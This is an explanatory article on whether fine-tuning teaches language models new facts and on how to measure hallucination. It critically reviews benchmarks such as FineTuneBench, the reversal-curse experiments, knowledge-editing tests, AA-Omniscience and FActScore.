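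In the main experiment, self-distillation left held-out accuracy at 90.8%, compared with 78.0% for standard SFT, and the model still learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts. Methods that restrict the parameters directly did less well, with the best of them, LoRA, reaching 83.4%.

If the company needs only a new format or tone, it can try to keep the model from learning any facts. The researchers did this by training only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and freezing everything else. The model learned 1% of the Unknown facts and kept 93.1% of the held-out ones. But the paper is inconsistent, because according to one of its appendices, training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, and only a single part of it should be trained. A company would have to test the method on its own model.

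### A run on ordinary instructions

Few companies train on thousands of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the small Qwen model for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. A larger language model picked out the examples that contained facts and wrote questions about those facts. The researchers held out 1,000 of the questions and tested the 229 that were HighlyKnown. They measured general quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer and a tie counts as half a win.

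| Training | AlpacaEval, epoch 4 (%) | Held-out facts, epoch 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Standard SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Standard SFT raised the general score by nearly 12 points and left the model slightly worse on facts it had known. Measured from the untuned model, the loss was about 2.5 points, or six questions out of 229, which could easily be chance. The paper emphasises a larger loss of 7.4 points, measured from 86.9%, the highest accuracy that any of the three runs reached at any epoch. That peak is probably partly luck, because it is the best of many measurements. The AlpacaEval scores come from only 200 instructions, and repeated tests of the same untuned model varied by a point or two, so the small lead of self-distillation over standard SFT is weak evidence that it works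 better.

The change in the standard run's accuracy during training is more worrying than its final score. Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 86.9% at epoch 3, probably because the model was getting better at answering questions, then fell to 80.3% at epoch 4, a loss of 15 correct answers out of 229. The researchers selected the epoch 4 version for its AlpacaEval score, and a developer who chose the same way would have released the model just after this drop.

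## How can one tell whether a taught fact was learned or only its wording?

Suppose the pump company trains its assistant on the 130 or so ratings it lacked, and the assistant then answers every training question correctly. It may have learned the ratings, or only that "10 bar" follows the exact wording of a training question. Customers will rarely use that wording, so the company has to test each rating with questions phrased in other ways.

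### Seven questions about one pump

Take a pump called the T-40, with a limit of 10 bar, and suppose that no other pump in the T series has that limit. The training data contained one question about it. The company could use seven tests to find out what the assistant learned from that example:

| Test | Example | Right answer | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training question | What is the maximum operating pressure of the T-40? | 10 bar | Training stored an answer to this wording |
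| Paraphrase | How much pressure can a T-40 take? | 10 bar | The answer does not depend on the exact wording |
| Yes/no consequence | Can I run a T-40 at 12 bar? | No | The assistant can apply the figure as well as repeat it |
| Comparison | Which can take more pressure, the T-40 or the T-60? | The T-60 | The assistant can combine two figures that it learned separately |
| Reversed question | Which T-series pump has a limit of 10 bar? | The T-40 | The assistant can get from the figure to the pump |
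| Longer task | Write installation notes for a T-40. | Notes that give the limit as 10 bar | The figure comes up when nobody asks for it |
| Near miss | What is the maximum operating pressure of the T-45? (No such pump exists.) | A refusal | The figure belongs to this pump, not to every question that looks similar |

The tests get harder roughly from top to bottom, but an assistant could fail the comparison and still answer the reversed question.

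Guessing matters most for the yes/no questions. If the assistant can use a share *s* of the ratings and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}=\frac{1+s}{2}$$

A score of 70% therefore means that the assistant can use only about 40% of the ratings. The company can reduce the effect of guessing by asking two questions about each pump, one above its limit and one below, and requiring both answers to be right. An assistant that guesses at random will then pass a quarter of the time, and one that always says "no" will never pass.

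A wrong answer to a harder question does not prove that the assistant failed to learn the rating, because it may be bad at the task itself. To check, the company can put the data sheets in the prompt and ask again. If the assistant still gets the comparison wrong, more training on ratings won't help.

The near miss catches an assistant that answers "10 bar" to any question about a T-series pump's pressure. Such an assistant would pass the training question and the paraphrase. The near miss is useful only alongside the other tests, because an assistant that declines every question would also pass it.

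### Five commercial models in 2024

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran most of these tests on five models, using OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services. Some of the new facts they taught came from Associated Press stories published in September 2024, after the models' training data ended. Others described 25 invented people, each with a weight, height, age, occupation, favourite colour and city. They also taught updates to existing knowledge, using real changes in medical guidelines and made-up new names for functions in scikit-learn, a programming library. They trained on 150 questions about the invented people and 50 from each of the other three sets.

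GPT-4o graded the answers, and the table gives the percentage that were correct. Where it shows two figures, they are the scores before and after tuning.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: training question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News: paraphrase | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| News: date changed | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
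| People: training question | 100 | 99 | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| People: paraphrase | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| People: yes/no | 38 → 45 | 63 → 54 | 57 → 61 | 54 → 58 | 61 → 59 |
| People: comparison | 37 → 30 | 35 → 29 | 34 → 39 | 36 → 31 | 35 → 33 |
| Code: training question | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Code: writing a line of code | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medicine: training question | 96 | 60 | 72 | 16 | 26 |
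| Medicine: advice on a patient | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |

The OpenAI models memorised nearly all of the new facts, but GPT-4o got only 19% of the paraphrased questions about people right, while the smaller GPT-4o mini got 89%. So the same training data can produce very different results in two models from one developer. For the news questions, the researchers also replaced the standing instructions that came with each question, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from that change rather than the new wording.

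GPT-4o mini scored 98% on paraphrased news questions, but its responses to questions with a changed year cast doubt on whether it had learned the facts. One news question asked for the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024, which was 103 degrees Fahrenheit. When the researchers changed the year to one in the future, the only right response was to decline, but a tuned model still answered 103 degrees. GPT-4o mini declined only 4% of such questions. The training data contained no refusals, so a habit of always answering may also have contributed to this low rate.

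On the yes/no questions, GPT-4o mini made the largest gain, from 38% to 45%, which is still worse than guessing. It could state 89% of the facts when asked in a paraphrase, so missing knowledge can't explain such a low score. If it had used all of those facts and guessed on the remaining 11%, we would expect a score of about 94% (89% plus half of 11%). Wu and colleagues write that no model improved on comparisons, although their table shows a small gain for GPT-4o, from 34% to 39%. The other four models got worse.

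Even the small gains may be overstated, because the researchers tested the models at several points during up to 30 epochs of training and reported the best score for each test. They tested the new facts at four points. With 150 questions and a true accuracy of 38%, a score would typically be off by about four points in either direction by chance. The best of four independent scores would on average be about four points too high, which is more than half of GPT-4o mini's seven-point gain. The real bias is probably smaller, because successive versions of one model make many of the same errors. But a company should still choose the version using one set of questions and report its score on another.

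Wu and colleagues report an average generalisation accuracy of 37% for new facts and 19% for updates. Both averages include the Gemini models, which mostly failed the training questions, so their scores don't measure whether memorised facts generalise. Without the Gemini models, the averages are about 60% and 25%.

The researchers conclude that updating a fact is harder than teaching a new one, but they used different tests for the two. The 37% comes from paraphrases and the 19% from medical advice and coding tasks. For example, GPT-4o learned to answer that routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, now starts at 75 for adults without other conditions. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old, it recommended the vaccine and gave the old threshold of 60. This may be because the old fact persisted, or because any newly taught fact is hard to use in a longer task. The poor yes/no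 scores for the invented people, about whom the models had no old facts, suggest the second explanation accounts for at least some of the gap.

Wu and colleagues also tried training on sentences with the answer masked and on plain statements of the fact, but neither worked better than questions and answers. With more training, accuracy on paraphrases kept rising even after the models had memorised the training questions. But longer training on unknown facts also does more damage to known ones, so the pump company faces a trade-off.

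These scores are out of date, since all five models are several generations old and OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning. A current model could recall the limits of the T-40 and the T-60 one at a time and then compare them, so the company should run the comparison test both with and without reasoning.

### Corrections that do not spread

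HalluEditBench, the benchmark that checks for errors before an edit, applies similar tests to seven methods of correcting individual facts. Huang and colleagues score five properties:

- **Efficacy** is accuracy on the question that the model originally got wrong.
- **Generalisation** is accuracy on other questions about the same fact, including paraphrases, yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and reversed ones.
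- **Portability** is accuracy on questions that require further steps. If an edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist's country of birth should change from Russia to Poland.
- **Locality** is the share of answers to other questions about the same subject, such as who runs OpenAI, that stay the same.
- **Robustness** is how often the model keeps the corrected answer when a user insists, up to ten times, that it is wrong.

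The fine-tuning method FT-M scored almost 100% on older datasets, but its efficacy on verified errors was only about 60% for Llama2-7B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. The two most effective methods do not change the model's parameters. ICE puts the new fact in the prompt, and GRACE stores corrections in a separate memory that the model uses for relevant questions.

GRACE was the best method on the original questions but did worse than the unedited model on other questions about the same facts. Testing only the original questions would have missed this decline. Apart from ICE, the methods improved generalisation only slightly or reduced it. On questions with two to six steps, most edited models did worse than unedited ones, and even ICE helped only a little.

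Locality was below 40% on two of the three models for every method except FT-M and ICE. This measure is somewhat crude because it counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as damage, and an unchanged wrong answer as a success. The company would do better to count the answers that went from right to wrong.

How well corrections survived repeated objections depended heavily on the model. Llama2-7B stopped giving most of the corrected answers, whichever method had made the corrections. On the other two models, corrections made with ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite specific parameters, held up well, while those made with ICE and GRACE did not. The pump company could test for this by adding a customer reply such as "Are you sure? My old catalogue has 16 bar."

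### Facts that work in only one direction

The reversed question deserves separate attention because models can fail it completely after passing the paraphrase. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 facts with the name before the description and 30 with the description first, and trained on 30 paraphrases of each that kept the original order. They then asked about each fact in both directions, using wordings that were not in the training data. These are the percentages of exact matches for the largest version of GPT-3:

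| Order in training | Question in the same order | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. On reversed questions, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Training on other facts in both orders might have taught the model that such sentences are reversible, but it didn't help. Neither did larger models, other training settings, or a switch to questions and answers.

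The training loss explains why this can happen. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A after B is

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(B\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If the other terms stay fixed, this probability should rise too. But a language model computes each probability directly from the text so far, not from the other probability, and nothing in the loss rewards it for keeping the two consistent. Models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the failure is not one of logic.

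Berglund and colleagues saw a similar gap in facts that GPT-4 had learned before release. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked about her, it could not name her son. They collected 1,573 pairs of celebrities and parents by asking GPT-4 for the parents. When they asked for the children instead, it named the child in 33% of the pairs. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because the researchers don't know what text GPT-4 trained on, and they only used pairs for which it had already named the parent. Newer models have the problem too. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5's rate of recall failures roughly doubled when they also counted reversed questions.

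A customer who asks which T-series pump has a limit of 10 bar is asking a reversed question. If the company wants the assistant to help people choose pumps, it should also write training examples that go from the limit to the pump.

The fine-tuning experiment is also good evidence that fine-tuning can teach facts. After training on 30 versions of each sentence, GPT-3 was tested on new wordings that kept the trained order. It answered correctly 96.7% of the time when the description came first and 50.0% when the name came first. Wu and colleagues trained on one wording of each fact, and their OpenAI models scored from 19% to 98% on paraphrases. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the variety in the training text helped.

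### Restating a fact in many ways

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, argue that a model can store a fact without being able to extract it. The model may reproduce a passage but fail questions about its contents, and later training on questions and answers may not fix this. To address the problem, they propose varying how the original training text expresses each fact.

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested this remedy on three models with 7 billion parameters. They used continued pre-training, which trains a model to predict ordinary text, so their experiment is not a direct test of SFT. The text came from Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. In one condition, they added ten paraphrases of each passage, written by GPT-4. They also tested retrieval,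 in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt. The test had 910 multiple-choice questions, and these are the percentages of right answers:

| Model | Untuned | Trained on the original text | Trained with paraphrases | Untuned, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
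| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 |

Training on the original text barely helped Mistral and made Llama much worse. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases for all three models. However, ten paraphrases also give the model far more text to train on, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of repetition. The untuned scores are well above the 25% expected from random guessing, because the models could work out or already knew parts of some answers. Without the untuned scores for comparison, Mistral's 58.8% would suggest it had learned much more than it did.

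Retrieval did far better than training in every case. It had an advantage because GPT-4 had written each question from a passage in the collection, but the pump company has the same advantage, since it has a data sheet for every pump. Combining the two methods was worse than retrieval alone. Mistral's accuracy with retrieval fell from 87.5% to 83.0% when the researchers used the version trained on paraphrases, so a company that already gives the model its data sheets could lose accuracy by also training on them.

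### Newer methods for teaching facts

Paraphrases cost money, and a company may not want to send private documents to an outside model. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, get variety more cheaply by damaging the training text at random. Each time the model goes through a passage, their method replaces some of the input tokens with a mask symbol or with random tokens, but the model still has to predict the original ones. The loss is

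$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(s_t\mid\tilde s_{<t})$$

where *s*ₜ is the correct next token and *s̃* is the damaged text before it. The model never trains on exactly the same input twice, so it can't rely on one exact sequence of words to produce the fact.

They trained Mistral-7B on two technical manuals, descriptions of 24 invented companies and text about obscure Wikipedia subjects. They then asked questions about those documents, with separate questions for choosing settings and for the final test. The average score over the four sets was 13.8% before training, 17.6% after ordinary continued pre-training and 27.7% with random replacements.

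These questions test taught facts in a new form, since the models trained on documents, not the questions. In one example, the correct answer was that Emily Chen, a former kindergarten teacher, founded a publishing company. The model with ordinary training named Emily Carter, a graphic designer, so it had learned part of the fact and invented the rest. The model trained on damaged text answered correctly.

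The improvement was much smaller on other models. Compared with ordinary training, random replacements raised the average by 0.7 points on Qwen3-14B and 0.5 on Llama-2-7B, and masking raised it by about two points on Qwen. The ten-point gain on Mistral therefore doesn't reliably predict how much another model would learn.

The invented companies provide a cleaner test because no model could have known about them. The researchers also tried two ways of generating extra text about them. One was paraphrasing. The other was EntiGraph, a method of synthetic continued pre-training by Yang and colleagues, which has a language model write about how the people, products and other things in a document relate to each other. The table shows accuracy on 689 test questions and the total computing cost, including the cost of writing the new text:

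| Training for Mistral-7B | Accuracy (%) | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 6.8 | – |
| Ordinary training | 13.6 | 1.0 |
| Masked text | 27.6 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrases | 27.4 | 9.9 |
| EntiGraph | 36.1 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases, masked | 43.4 | 14.8 |
| EntiGraph, masked | 53.1 | 14.8 |

The best combination scored nearly four times as high as ordinary training. The untuned model's 6.8% can only come from guesses or lenient grading. If the trained model benefited equally from these, it could answer about half of the questions from what it had learned. EntiGraph produced about twice as much text as the paraphrases, so its advantage may come partly from quantity.

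Pulivarthi and colleagues did not test comparisons, reversed questions or near misses separately. Two other papers report progress on reversed questions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and report far better results on reversed questions for the same amount of computing. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that BICO, a modified fine-tuning objective, raised Llama's accuracy on one reversal task from zero to about 70%. The reversal curse therefore comes from ordinary training methods, not from a limit on what a model's parameters can hold.

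Some results that seem to show a model learned the facts it was taught do not show that. In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) train a hypernetwork, a second network that reads a set of facts and produces small changes to a language model's parameters. They trained it on 1.25 million questions and used four test sets of 10,000 questions each. One set covered the same subject areas as the training data. The other three covered subjects they had left out of training, namely philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering. One of these three used the original wording, one used paraphrases and one used multiple-choice questions.

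As the language model grew, the hypernetwork's loss on the paraphrased questions fell faster than that of full fine-tuning. According to the fitted curves, doubling the model's size cuts the loss by about 7% with the hypernetwork and 5% with full fine-tuning. But no fact or subject in any of the four test sets appeared in training, so the tests can't measure whether the model remembers what it was taught. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the hypernetwork receives the relevant fact at test time. If it does, the test resembles looking up the answer in a supplied text. Otherwise, a right answer must come from what the model already knew, from deduction or from luck. The researchers report loss and not the percentage of right answers, so it is also unclear how many more questions the model would answer correctly.

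### Testing after varied training

If the pump company follows this research and trains on many versions of each fact, its tests become harder to design. Once the training data include yes/no questions about the T-40, the model may again be giving only a memorised reply when it answers such a question correctly.

The company can solve this by varying the types of question from pump to pump. It could train on plain statements and paraphrases for all 130 pumps, add yes/no questions for 65 of them, and test with yes/no questions about the other 65. A good score on the test would show that the assistant can use ratings in a way it practised only on other pumps. The company can do the same with comparisons and reversed questions. Berglund and colleagues used this design, training on some facts in both orders, and found that their models still did not reverse the facts they had seen in only one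 order.

### Is it true that fine-tuning cannot add knowledge?

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts. The OpenAI models in FineTuneBench memorised almost every new fact, and GPT-3 could often answer questions worded in new ways after training on varied sentences. Wrong answers after tuning therefore don't show that a model's parameters couldn't store the facts.

In the models tested so far, training on one question and answer per fact does not reliably teach facts the model can use. GPT-4o mini still handled most paraphrases, so the company has to measure the result for its own model. A model is less likely to succeed at yes/no questions, comparisons or using the fact in a longer task than at paraphrases. If ordinary training presents a fact in only one order, the model usually can't answer the reversed question.

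Varied text and changed training methods do better, but the best score for the invented companies was only 53%. That would be a large improvement for a research method, but it is too low for pressure limits. Ovadia and colleagues' results also support supplying the document when one exists. Their models are old, and a better training method might narrow the gap, but it would have to beat an assistant that can read "10 bar" from the data sheet.

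## Did the model fabricate less because it knows more or because it answers less?

A model makes fewer false claims if it learns more facts, and also if it answers fewer questions. Suppose the pump company tunes three copies of its assistant, which started with 240 right ratings and 160 invented ones. Each copy now gives 100 wrong ratings:

| Assistant | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of all 400 (%) | Right, of those it answered (%) |
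|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 240 | 160 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Learned 60 missing ratings | 300 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Declines for 60 pumps it knows nothing about | 240 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 71 |
| Declines at random | 150 | 100 | 150 | 38 | 60 |

The error rate fell from 40% to 25% in all three copies, but only one gained knowledge, and only that copy gives more right answers than before. The copy that declines at random gives 90 fewer right answers. Its accuracy on the questions it still answers is unchanged, because declining removed the same share of right and wrong answers.

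### Right, wrong and declined

For questions with short answers, a grader can therefore label each reply right, wrong or declined. Kalai and colleagues published these shares for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last row follows from the others:

| Share of questions (%) | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
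| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Right, among those answered | 24 | 46 |

The older o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than the newer model, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model is almost twice as accurate on the questions it answers. These results don't suggest that the newer model knows more, but it might, because o4-mini's correct answers include lucky guesses and the newer model may know some of the answers it declined to give. Asking it the declined questions again with an instruction to guess would test this.

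According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a prompted ChatGPT model labels each reply using the reference answer. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty, mostly because questions are ambiguous or websites disagree. A faulty question usually counts against a model both before and after tuning, so it rarely creates a difference between the two. But the way the grader labels hedged answers can create one. If tuning teaches the pump assistant to write "probably 16 bar, but please check" and the grader labels that "declined", fabrication will appear to fall even though customers still read the same wrong figure.

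### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Most benchmarks score answers as right or wrong, which rewards a model for guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a judge scores answers from 1 to 10, and the rubric may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications.

They propose telling the model in the prompt how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score of an answer with probability *p* of being right is then

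$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The peer-reviewed version is Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. There, Kalai and his co-authors call tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations, and point out that they show whether a model declines more often when the stakes are higher.

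Changing the penalty for wrong ratings can reverse a ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, the untuned pump assistant scores 240 − 160 = 80 and the copy that declines at random scores 50. With a penalty of 9, they score −1,200 and −750, so the random copy is ahead. At that penalty, an assistant that declined all 400 questions would score 0 and beat every assistant in the table. The company should choose the penalty before seeing any results and publish the three counts next to the score.

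### A current benchmark with a penalty

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark on this principle for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and refusals leave it unchanged. In October 2026 the company launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

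Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its definition implies, Fable gets about 22% of the questions wrong and refuses or partly answers only about 10%.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not right. Carbon's is 11%, which, combined with its net score, implies that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Carbon gives fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but leads because it declines more often.

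The hallucination rate can mislead when reported without accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the October results, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score. This implies that it answers no more than about half of the questions correctly. On the previous set of questions, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Given how the rate is defined, MiniCPM5-1B must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question it didn't get right.

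A model's knowledge can also grow without any change in how often it guesses when it lacks the answer. When Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on the original benchmark, its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By the spring of 2026, the top net score Artificial Analysis listed was 33, on an easier set of questions than today's.

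Kalai and colleagues argue that such specialised tests will change little while the main leaderboards reward guessing. At least one leaderboard has changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience v1.1 among the nine evaluations in the company's headline index.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

Installation notes or a biography contain many claims, some true and some false, so one label per answer is too coarse. FActScore, which Lin and colleagues used for their biographies, scores the claims separately. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split an answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. For each statement, software retrieves passages from a source that the evaluator has chosen, such as Wikipedia, and a language model judges whether the passages support it. An answer *y* with a set of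 claims *A*_y gets the score

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported}]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts that it answers. Each step can go wrong.

Splitting a response into claims can produce some that nobody can check. Becker and colleagues found that the original splitting prompt, which Min and colleagues designed for biographies, often does this on other text. For example, it extracts "He has appeared in numerous films" without saying who "he" is. All claims also count equally, so in a description of a pump, a wrong pressure limit would lower the score no more than a wrong paint colour, and a model can raise its score by adding safe generalities. Becker and colleagues' grader accepted a claim that a singer had released several albums even though the model had invented the singer's whole career.

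Checking claims against retrieved text fails when the evidence is on a page that wasn't retrieved. Min and colleagues reread 30 claims by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, that human annotators had marked as unsupported. In three cases the annotators were wrong, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own Wikipedia page. In another, Wikipedia contradicted itself. Five claims were matters of opinion, which the method isn't meant to handle.

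For the verification step, Min and colleagues compared several automatic graders with human annotators on biographies by three systems. Each column gives the FActScore that one system received:

| Grader | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT, with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA 7B, with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
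| LLaMA 7B, with passages and a second check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

When ChatGPT graded without passages, it marked most of InstructGPT's fabrications as true. LLaMA with passages scored PerplexityAI almost exactly right but overrated ChatGPT by 17 points, which put the two in the wrong order. A second check, based on how predictable the claim's words are, fixed this but made LLaMA underrate PerplexityAI by 10 points. The paper's abstract reports an error below 2%, which is true only if one picks the best grader for each system.

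When the same grader scores a model before and after tuning, the grader's bias cancels out only if it is the same for both sets of answers. The bias differs in every case in this table. Since tuning changes how a model writes, someone should check a sample of the grader's verdicts by hand for each version.

A model can raise its FActScore without knowing anything new by giving shorter answers, because claims near the end of an answer are less accurate than those near the beginning. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar FActScores, although GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37, and refused less often. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of refusals and the average number of claims with every score.

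Papers also calculate FActScore differently. Suppose a model gets 9 of 10 claims right about one person, gets 10 of 40 right about another and declines to write about a third. Min and colleagues' definition averages 90% and 25%, which gives 57.5%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes the score as all supported claims divided by all claims, which gives 38%. Becker and colleagues treat a refusal as a fully supported answer, so they would average 90%, 25% and 100%, which gives about 72%.

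### Five ways to prepare the same training data

Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether a model fabricates less if its training answers contain only facts it already holds. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model from Alibaba, on 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They prepared the answers in five ways:

- Standard SFT uses the human answers as they are.
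- FLAME, whose pilot study tested biographies written with and without documents, replaces the answers to factual prompts with the base model's own.
- UNIT_cut deletes claims from the human answers if the base model gives them a low probability.
- Evidence Rewrite has the base model write the answers and keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports.
- Recall Rewrite keeps a claim from the human answer only if the base model can recall it under questioning.

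Recall Rewrite is the paper's main proposal. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini splits each human answer into claims and sets aside those that need no knowledge, such as opinions. For every other claim it writes five questions. The base model answers each question twice, and gpt-5-mini judges whether each answer confirms the claim, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it. If *e*_j and *d*_j are the numbers of confirming and contradicting answers to question *j*, the filter keeps the claim when

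$$\left|\{j:e_j\ge 1\}\right|\ge 2\quad\text{and}\quad\left|\{j:d_j\ge 1\}\right|\le 2$$

The filter keeps a claim only if the base model states it in answer to at least two questions and contradicts it in answer to no more than two. One human answer said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. This is true, but the base model said 27% all ten times, so the filter removed the claim.

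The filter makes mistakes. It removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596, even though nine of the ten answers gave that year, because three questions also got answers naming a wrong city.

The filter removed about a fifth of the claims that needed knowledge. gpt-5-mini then rewrote the answers without those claims. For 302 prompts, it judged that too little was left and wrote a refusal instead.

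### The Biography figures

The researchers asked each tuned model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The number of unsupported claims in this table is calculated from the paper's other figures. If *S* supported claims make up a share *p* of all claims, then *S*(1 − *p*)/*p* claims are unsupported.

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported (%) | FActScore |
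|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0 | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,830 | 34.0 | 33.4 |
| UNIT_cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,140 | 45.1 | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2 | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite more than doubles the FActScore of standard SFT and cuts unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000. It also declines to write about half of the people and makes half as many correct claims.

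Much of the 76.4 comes from counting each refusal as a perfect answer. If *x* is the average score of the 248 biographies that the model did write, then

$$\frac{252\times 100+248\,x}{500}=76.4,\qquad x\approx 52$$

The same calculation for standard SFT, which refused four times, gives about 34. So the gap between the two models shrinks from 42 points to 18 when we exclude refusals.

Even 34 against 52 is not a fair comparison, because the two averages cover different people. Recall Rewrite wrote about the 248 it found easier, while standard SFT also wrote about the obscure ones. Becker and colleagues report results for the 248 people whom both models covered:

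| Average per biography | Standard SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 14.7 | 10.3 |
| False claims | 15.6 | 8.0 |
| True (%) | 49 | 56 |

The share of true claims about the same people therefore differs by only about eight points. The standard model made roughly 5,100 false claims and 1,400 true ones about the people Recall Rewrite declined to describe. Those 5,100 account for nearly three quarters of the total reduction in false claims. Replacing the standard model's biographies of those people with refusals would give it a FActScore of roughly 74, even with its other biographies unchanged.

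Becker and colleagues say the higher score reflects a more cautious model, not better factual writing at equal coverage. But the people Recall Rewrite declined to write about were mostly ones standard SFT got wrong. Standard SFT answered for 248 of these 252 people, and for 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. Only its biography of the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was mostly right.

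In a few cases, the Recall Rewrite model also produced facts that the standard SFT model did not. When asked about Monocle3, software for analysing genetic data, the standard model described a brain implant, while the Recall Rewrite model described the software and made no false claims. Recall Rewrite only removes facts from the training data, so it cannot have taught the model new ones. The model must have been better at using facts it had already learned. But such cases were outnumbered, and on average the Recall Rewrite model made fewer true claims about the same person than the standard model did.

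UNIT_cut gets less attention in the paper, but it may be the more interesting result for a company that can't accept many refusals. It made nearly the same number of correct claims as standard SFT and about a third fewer unsupported ones. It hardly ever refused, which is the main reason its FActScore is much lower than Recall Rewrite's.

All of these comparisons are between tuned models, so they show how the choice of training answers matters but not whether tuning made the base model better or worse.

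### WildHalu and other models

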